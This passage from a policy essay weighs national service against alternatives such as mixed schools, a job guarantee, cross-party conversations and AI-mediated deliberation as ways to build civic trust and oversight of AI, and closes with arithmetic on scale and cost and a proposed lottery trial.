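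Kaplan and colleagues found no increase in turnout, but Polipciuc, Cörvers and Montizaan (2021), in *Peers' Race in Adolescence and Voting Behavior*, compared year groups within the same American high schools and found that pupils in more diverse year groups were 2.6% more likely to vote six years later. This is a relative increase, equivalent to turnout rising from 50% to about 51%, so the three studies' results differ less than they seem to.

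Mixed schooling could reach almost every child, and is likely to reach more people than any service programme, but only if families stay in the schools. In Louisville, white pupils assigned to busing were more likely to leave the public schools, often for Catholic ones. A compulsory service scheme with generous exemptions could lose its richest recruits in the same way. Schools also take a long time to have an effect. A child who entered a mixed primary school in 2027 would not vote until the late 2030s, by which time AI may have taken over much of the work that gives people leverage.

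### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

If AI removed shared work, a government could try to replace it with guaranteed jobs. Austria's employment service began testing this in October 2020 in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, where researchers in the 1930s had studied the effects of a factory closure. The programme offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Participants first trained for about eight weeks. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but more joined a new social enterprise that did gardening, carpentry, childcare and renovation. Taking a job was voluntary, and everyone who was offered one accepted.

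Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months before the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when only the early starters had begun their jobs. The early starters' income was €392 a month higher. They also felt more active and more recognised by others, and they scored 0.11 higher on a 0-to-1 index based on Jahoda's list of the benefits of work. Results for social contact were mixed.

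Trust was 0.04 higher among the early starters, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Kasy and Lehner had not expected trust to change in a few months, and they treat the lack of a clear effect as a sign that participants were not just giving the answers researchers wanted. But only 42 people answered the question, and the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.13 to a rise of about 0.21, so it provides almost no evidence on whether shared work builds trust. The main results do not include voting or other civic activity.

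When Kasy and Lehner repeated the survey a year later, they compared participants with similar unemployed people in other towns and found that the gains had largely lasted. But the participants were still in the programme, so this does not show whether the gains lasted after it ended in March 2024. The comparison is also less reliable because only 30% of the people in the other towns took part in that survey.

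The pilot was small, with 112 eligible people over three and a half years. Its budget was €7.4 million, or about €66,000 per person, although the state would have paid many of them unemployment benefits anyway. A national guarantee could reach everyone who had been out of work for long enough, but at present it would mostly bring unemployed people into contact with each other. If AI put accountants and lorry drivers out of work at the same time, the programme's participants would be more mixed. Participants in Gramatneusiedl could suggest projects and helped refurbish the local museum, but the scheme gave them no formal power.

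### Conversations across party lines

Online conversations are much cheaper than any of these programmes, and they seem to work well. In Lowe's pooled experiments, effects were about 0.25 SD larger when contact took place online than in person, even though most of the online participants only exchanged text messages. He suggests three possible reasons. People may feel less anxious when they are not face to face. Online experiments may be more carefully run, with participants who pay closer attention. Or participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly.

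What divides people may matter as much as whether they meet online or in person. Six of Lowe's seven online experiments paired supporters of rival parties, and apparently none of the in-person ones did. People may find it easier to change their minds about the other party than about another religion or caste. *We Need to Talk*, an experiment in which ordinary Republicans and Democrats met to discuss politics, offers some support for this. The researchers' article in The Fulcrum, *Reducing hostility with cross-party conversations*, reports that talking in person reduced hostility by almost 20%. But Lowe's one online experiment about religion also found strong effects.

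In one of the online experiments, reported in *Partisan Group Threat and the Consequences of Cross-partisan Conversation*, Rossiter and Carlson (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans just after Biden's inauguration in January 2021. Some pairs chatted online about the 2020 election for eight minutes. In the other pairs, each person worked alone on a short essay about the election. The conversation made people feel warmer towards the other party by 6.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the effect was still 4.5 points three days later.

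The 2022 draft gives the three-day effect as a 0.24 SD fall in hostility. Lowe, who cites a later version of the paper, gives 0.36 SD. An effect in standard deviations depends on which measure of spread the researchers divide by, so the effect in points is easier to interpret. On either figure, eight minutes of chat had a larger effect than the average for contact alone in Lowe's collection (0.08 SD).

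Some of that effect may not be real. Rossiter and Carlson doubt that participants were trying to please them, partly because the effect lasted three days. But participants who remembered the conversation could also have remembered its apparent purpose. Also, only 578 of the 1,032 people assigned to a pair were in pairs that finished the study, and people who disliked the conversation may have been more likely to drop out.

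The conversation did not change people's views on how fairly the election had been run, or their support for democratic values. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) concludes that the warmer feelings such conversations produce usually fade in the long term, and are more likely when people avoid subjects on which they disagree. Citizens who want to control a powerful company will eventually have to discuss those subjects. A more encouraging experiment, summarised in CIVICA's *Bridging the divide*, found that hostility was still lower three months later.

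Millions of people could take part at little cost, but they would have to want to. In the experiment that CIVICA describes, people preferred to talk to someone from their own side because they expected talking to an opponent to be uncomfortable. Those who did talk to an opponent enjoyed the conversation as much as those who talked to someone from their own side.

### Can AI help groups agree?

AI could also run the conversation. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a public question. The AI then drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support, and revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

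This could make assemblies cheaper to run, but participants who send their opinions to a machine and read its summary have little contact with one another. They can agree on a statement without getting to know the other people in the group. If an assembly were deciding on rules for AI companies, it would also be unwise to let one of those companies' models draft the conclusions without independent checks.

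Automation might also allow many more people to deliberate. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin examines whether an automated process could spread the benefits beyond small assemblies, using a larger experiment with a follow-up a year later at the American midterm elections. Even if automation can do this, a million people deliberating online would have no more formal power than 500 in a hotel unless someone had to act on their conclusions.

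### Comparison with national service

None of these studies found a clear rise in generalised trust, and most did not measure it, so they do not show that the alternatives build trust between strangers better than service does. The better reasons for choosing the alternatives are their reach, their cost and the power they give participants. Juries and well-designed assemblies let people take part in decisions immediately, whereas people in a service programme may do so only later. Governments could also combine the two, for example by having young people in service spend a week deliberating on a local decision, with the council obliged to respond.

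| Institution | Contact | Participation afterwards | Reach | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military service | Months of living together; most mixed when recruits serve away from home | More interest in politics in Denmark; higher turnout in some studies | Potentially a whole age group, but often only men | None, though soldiers can refuse orders |
| Civilian service | Often a year; the mix depends on recruitment and postings | Higher turnout after Teach For America; no clear rise after AmeriCorps | Mostly volunteers; graduates in Nigeria | None |
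| Criminal juries | Hours or days with a small group | Perhaps 4 to 7 points higher turnout among infrequent voters | People called at random, limited by the number of trials | Binding verdict in one case |
| Assemblies and deliberative polls | A weekend or more in mixed groups | More attention to politics; effect on turnout unclear | Usually hundreds at most | Advisory, unless politicians commit to act |
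| Mixed schools | Daily, for years | Little or no change in turnout | Almost every child, if families stay | None |
| Job guarantee | Daily, mostly with other people who had been unemployed | Unknown | People out of work for many months | None |
| Online conversations | Minutes with one person | Unknown | Potentially millions | None |

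## How much could a national service programme change a whole country?

Courts can call only a limited number of jurors, but a government could extend national service to a whole generation. In 2026, several Americans proposed expanding it in response to AI, and some wanted to extend it to every young adult in the country. Most of these proposals are mainly about jobs, and trust between citizens is at best a secondary aim.

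### What the proposals would fund

AmeriCorps and its sister programmes offer about 75,000 places a year. Sperling and Waldman (2026), in *The Solution to the AI Catch-22*, want more of these places for people in their twenties, and a way to add many more quickly if entry-level hiring gets worse. Graduates who start work in a recession earn less for at least 10 to 15 years, and Sperling and Waldman think a service job could prevent some of that loss. They accept that some economists doubt AI has eliminated many jobs so far, but think the extra places would be worthwhile either way.

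*Powering Workforce Resilience in the Age of AI* (Mote, Ameral and colleagues, 2026), published by the campaign group Voices for National Service and three partners, focuses on skills and proposes nine reforms to AmeriCorps. Members could spend up to half their time in training, compared with the usual limit of a fifth. They could use their education award for short courses and certificates, keep part of it if they left early for a job, and finish with a credential for skills such as teamwork.

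These reforms might help members' careers, but they would reduce the time members spend working together. Any effect of service on trust would be much smaller for someone who spends half of each week on a cybersecurity course and leaves after eight months. Teach For America participants who completed only part of their two years showed no consistent rise in voter turnout.

The American Service Project, a new campaign group, wants a programme of skilled trades and apprenticeships that leads to careers in construction, energy, education or health care. Its founder, Vicky Hausman, and Jason Mangone of the research group More in Common argued for it in *AI is eliminating the bottom rung. National service can replace it* (Washington Examiner, 2026). They also present service as a remedy for loneliness, since 30% of Americans under 30 said in their survey that they often felt isolated. They do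 not say how many places they want or what these would cost.

Squadron aims to provide jobs and strengthen cohesion. Each state would guarantee a year of public service at $25 an hour to anyone aged 18 to 25, and add a $10,000 investment bond for those who stay in the state until age 35. The bond could work against cohesion, because the lasting changes in Spain and Nigeria came from living in another region. A state could still send a recruit from its largest city to a farming county, but it would have to plan such placements.

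In *The case for Universal Basic…Service!*, the investor Esther Dyson is most concerned with cohesion. She imagines two years of full-time service between the ages of 18 and 23, voluntary at first and compulsory as soon as possible. Everyone would serve somewhere unlike home, doing work that involves other people. Dyson suggests funding the programme through taxes on AI and donations from AI billionaires. Sperling and Waldman note that Anthropic has launched a pilot that places young people in non-profits to help them use AI. Former participants might hesitate to investigate a company that had paid their wages, so a programme meant to strengthen oversight of AI would do better with funding that AI companies cannot withdraw.

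*Norton Introduces Bill to Expand AmeriCorps, Reduce Youth Unemployment* (Office of Congresswoman Norton, 2026) describes a bill to add 500,000 AmeriCorps places, which Norton justifies by AI's effect on entry-level jobs. *ACTION for National Service Act Reintroduced in House & Senate* (Voices for National Service) summarises another bill, from March 2026, that sets a ten-year goal of one million places a year.

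### Who supports it

In a poll for More in Common's *An Unexpected Solution to AI Economic Uncertainty*, more than eight in ten Democrats and Republicans supported voluntary, mainly civilian national service, but Americans opposed a mandatory version. Trump voters who objected to the mandatory version cited individual freedom and distrust of the federal government's ability or intentions.

The American Service Project, which campaigns for service, co-sponsored the poll. The poll defined service as voluntary work in fields such as health care and disaster response, which few people would object to. Support might fall if a question mentioned higher taxes. Support is also lower among the people who would serve, with 65% of Generation Z in favour.

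More in Common suggests that fear of losing jobs to AI could strengthen support for national service. Among people who thought AI very likely to replace jobs within three to five years, 42% strongly supported it, compared with roughly four in ten Democrats and Republicans overall, so the difference looks small.

### What exists now

Bennett recounts that federal funding cuts in spring 2025 sent tens of thousands of AmeriCorps members home without warning. A coalition of states sued, and according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Settlement Blocking Trump Administration from Repeating AmeriCorps Cuts* (2026), the case forced the administration to reinstate nearly $400 million of programmes and release more than $184 million in funds. The settlement, announced in September 2026, bars mass layoffs or grant terminations without legal authority or warning.

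Congress gave AmeriCorps $1.253 billion for the 2026 financial year. The administration then asked for $107.7 million for 2027, enough only to close the agency down, according to Voices for National Service's *White House Releases FY27 Budget Request*. In June a House of Representatives committee approved $1.22 billion, 2.6% less than in 2026, which Voices for National Service called an improvement on the House's recent proposals. AmeriCorps has kept most of its funding, but it has had to defend its existence while others proposed making it several times larger.

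France has replaced the Service national universel, a civic scheme for teenagers, with voluntary military service that aims to make the army more attractive, according to LCP's *Nouveau service militaire national* (2026). Volunteers aged 18 to 25 serve for at least ten months, and RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Frankräich* (2026) reports that numbers should reach 10,000 within four years, once the army has built enough barracks. *«C'est une magnifique institution»* (Ben Youssef Sudarovich, 2026) reports that nearly 3,000 had joined by early September. Even 10,000 volunteers would be little more than 1% of a French year group of roughly 800,000.

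Germany's new military service law took effect in January 2026. Young men must fill in a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, but service itself is voluntary unless parliament votes to make it compulsory. Both countries want more soldiers, so neither scheme's success will depend on whether recruits become more trusting.

### The arithmetic of scale

About 4 million Americans reach each age between 18 and 23, and the country has more than 260 million adults. A programme's effect on average trust depends on how many people serve and how much each one gains:

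change in average trust = (N × T × g) ÷ A

N is the number of people who serve each year, T is how many years the programme has run, g is the gain per person and A is the number of adults. Suppose 10% of each year group serves and everyone who does gains 0.1 standard deviations (SD) of trust, or about 5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. After ten years, the average has risen by

(400,000 × 10 × 0.1) ÷ 260,000,000 ≈ 0.0015 SD

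That is less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a country of 260 million adults, about 200,000 more people would say that most people can be trusted.

The table applies the same assumptions to programmes of different sizes, with each place going to a different young person for a year. It adds Norton's 500,000 places to the existing 75,000.

| Programme | Places a year | Share of a year group | Change after ten years (SD) | Percentage points |
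|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmeriCorps and sister programmes today | 75,000 | 2% | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| One in ten young people | 400,000 | 10% | 0.0015 | 0.08 |
| Norton's bill | 575,000 | 14% | 0.0022 | 0.11 |
| One million places | 1,000,000 | 25% | 0.0038 | 0.19 |
| Everyone | 4,000,000 | 100% | 0.015 | 0.8 |

Even universal service would raise the average by less than one percentage point in a decade, a change that would be hard to detect in a national poll. By comparison, the average fell by 12 points between 1972 and 2018.

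The assumed gain is also generous. The Danish lottery study found almost no effect on trust in strangers, although it could not rule out an effect of 0.1 SD. In Lowe's experiments, the average effect of contact alone was smaller than 0.1 SD.

The numbers are small mainly because most adults are too old to take part. After ten years of universal service, only about 15% of adults would have served. After about 60 years, nearly every adult would have served, and if the gains lasted for life, average trust would be up by the full 0.1 SD. Service could noticeably change one generation much sooner, because people in their twenties, who are the least trusting adults, would show the full gain within the first decade.

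Participants might also influence people who never served. Suppose each participant has ten relatives and friends who each gain a fifth as much as the participant did. Together, those ten people gain twice as much as the participant, which triples the total effect. Under this assumption, ten years of universal service would raise the average by about 0.046 SD, or 2.3 percentage points.

There is little evidence for a multiplier that large. The Nigerian programme for farmers and herders affected residents who took no direct part, but it gave whole communities a project to run. In Lebanon, the mixed groups had no effect on the children's parents. Spillovers can also be negative, as when a recruit who hated the year tells people at home about it.

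If the gain from service halves every five years, people who served nine years ago keep less than a third of it. Ten years of universal service then raise the average by only about 0.009 SD. Running the programme for longer adds little, because each new group of recruits mostly replaces gains that earlier groups have lost. The average would never rise by more than about 0.012 SD, or 0.6 percentage points. Whether the effects last therefore matters at least as much as how many people serve.

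Averages are also the wrong measure for some of what oversight needs, because a town needs only a few residents who understand public-records law. Suppose service turned one participant in 100 into someone who regularly attends council meetings and asks awkward questions. With 400,000 participants a year, that would produce 40,000 such people in a decade, or about two for each of America's roughly 19,500 municipal governments. No study has shown that service has this effect, but it could occur with almost no change in the national average. This possibility is a better reason to hope that service would help oversight than a rise in average trust would be.

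### What it would cost

AmeriCorps's 2026 budget divided by 75,000 places is about $17,000 each. This is a rough guide, because the budget also pays for older volunteers and excludes state and charity contributions. Squadron's wage of $25 an hour comes to $52,000 for a full year, or $65,000 with the 25% he adds for benefits, excluding administration and the bond. Dyson assumes $100,000 a year for pay and training.

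At $65,000 per person, a programme for one young person in ten would cost $26 billion a year, about 20 times AmeriCorps's present budget. If every young person served for one year, it would cost $260 billion a year. Dyson's version would have about 8 million people serving at any time and cost $800 billion a year.

This is a very expensive way to increase trust. If serving makes someone 5 percentage points more likely to trust strangers, producing one additional trusting person takes 20 participants and costs $1.3 million. Those participants would also have done a combined 20 years of work, such as tutoring children or rebuilding houses after floods, and the value of that work would have to justify most of the programme's cost.

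Advocates say the work more than pays for itself. Mote and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy ICF that estimated a return of $17.30 for every federal dollar spent on AmeriCorps. States and charities also pay part of the cost, so the return on all the money spent is lower. Such estimates also depend heavily on what analysts count. London Economics' *National Citizen Service Evaluation* (2026) valued the benefits of the English scheme's residential trips at £57.6 million based on effects on volunteering, plans for further study and personal skills, but at only £15.0 million based on changes in participants' wellbeing. It also found that households would be willing to pay £286.5 million a year in tax to fund the whole programme, which had a budget of £50.3 million.

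### Voluntary or compulsory?

A voluntary programme mostly attracts people who were already inclined to take part in public life. AmeriCorps members voted at almost the same high rate as people who had only asked about joining. A programme could therefore fill every place without reaching the young adults who trust nobody.

Higher pay could change who applies. People who join because $25 an hour is better than local warehouse pay are probably more typical of their age group than people willing to live on a small allowance for the sake of the work. But if AI makes entry-level jobs scarce, well-paid service could fill up with people who have no other options, while graduates with family connections go elsewhere. Teams would then be less mixed than the planners intended.

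A compulsory programme would include both distrustful and well-connected people. A commentary on Fox News argues that every American between 18 and 28 should have to serve for at least a year, because the country requires very little of its citizens. The obvious objection is that a free country should not take a year of someone's life without a very strong reason. A possible rise of less than one percentage point in average trust is not strong enough. An urgent need for carers or soldiers would be a better reason.

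Compulsion also creates burdens that don't appear in any budget. An apprentice electrician who has to leave for a year loses wages and progress, and the country goes without their work for that year. The state also has to pursue people who refuse and judge claims for exemption.

Resentment could also cancel out much of the benefit. If 80% of conscripts gained 0.1 SD of trust, but the other 20% resented the year and lost 0.2 SD as a result, the average gain would be 0.04 SD, less than half of what it would be if everyone gained 0.1 SD. Resentment may be one reason why European men who had been liable for the draft trusted political institutions slightly less than those who had narrowly escaped it.

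Even voluntary service has opponents on both the left and the right. From the left, The Nation's *Biden Should Invest in Communities, Not More Community Service*, written during Joe Biden's presidency, objects that service programmes offer low pay and no permanent jobs while governments cut food stamps and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. It adds that in the 1990s, one service member cost about as much as five new Pell Grants, the federal grants for poorer students. Norton's bill would partly meet this objection by setting the minimum allowance at twice the federal poverty line. But the places would still be temporary, and a school that can get a subsidised tutor for a year may put off hiring a teaching assistant.

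On the right, the White House wants to close AmeriCorps as part of a wider effort to shrink the government, and critics also point to its record of poor financial management. Mote and colleagues concede that recent audits found problems that need fixing, but say the charities that receive the grants already face strict checks. Distrust of government is harder to address, because many of the people whom advocates hope to make more trusting do not trust the federal government to run the programme. This is one argument for leaving it to states.

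### A trial that would settle more

A better trial would be affordable because it could use places the agency would pay for anyway. If 24,000 eligible people applied for 12,000 places, a lottery could decide who got an offer. The extra cost would mostly be travel, housing and surveys. The local organisations that normally choose their own members would have to accept the people chosen by lottery.

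A second draw would divide the 12,000 winners into four equal groups. Half the winners would join teams mixed by class, ethnicity and politics, and the rest teams that resembled their own neighbourhood. Within each half, some would serve near home and others in another region. Researchers could then separate the effect of mixed teams from the effect of living somewhere unfamiliar, which most existing studies cannot do. All the teams should do work in which members depend on one another, because in the West Bengal factory mixing improved attitudes only in such jobs.

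Five years after service ended, an independent organisation would survey everyone who entered the lottery, including those not offered a place. If the offer raises the share who serve by 60 percentage points and 60% of each group answer the survey, the trial could reliably detect a gain from serving as small as about 0.08 SD. It could detect a difference between mixed and unmixed teams of a little over 0.09 SD. In practice, both thresholds would be somewhat higher because teammates influence one another, so their answers are less independent.

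The survey should include the standard question on whether most people can be trusted, with the same wording each time. To measure organising, researchers could ask whether people had started or joined a campaign in the past year, and check voter files and the public records of council meetings. To measure monitoring, they could send everyone in the trial a letter saying that a local agency uses software to make decisions about residents and explaining how to ask for its records. They would then record who sent a request, who followed it up after an unhelpful reply, and who brought other people in.

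Before the draw, each applicant would name a parent and two friends, whom researchers would also survey to measure spillovers. Surveys after one year and after five would show how quickly any gains faded.

Researchers would need a separate experiment to find out whether any of this changes what officials do. A state could offer extra service places to 50 counties chosen at random from 100, then compare how often agencies in the two groups answered records requests or reversed bad decisions. An experiment with 100 counties would detect only a very large effect, but nobody has yet tried to measure the effect at all.

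Neither experiment would show what compulsory service does, because everyone in the lottery would have chosen to apply. Germany might eventually provide that evidence. Its new law allows random selection as a last resort if parliament votes for conscription and more men are eligible than the army needs. Researchers could then compare the men who were selected with those who were not.
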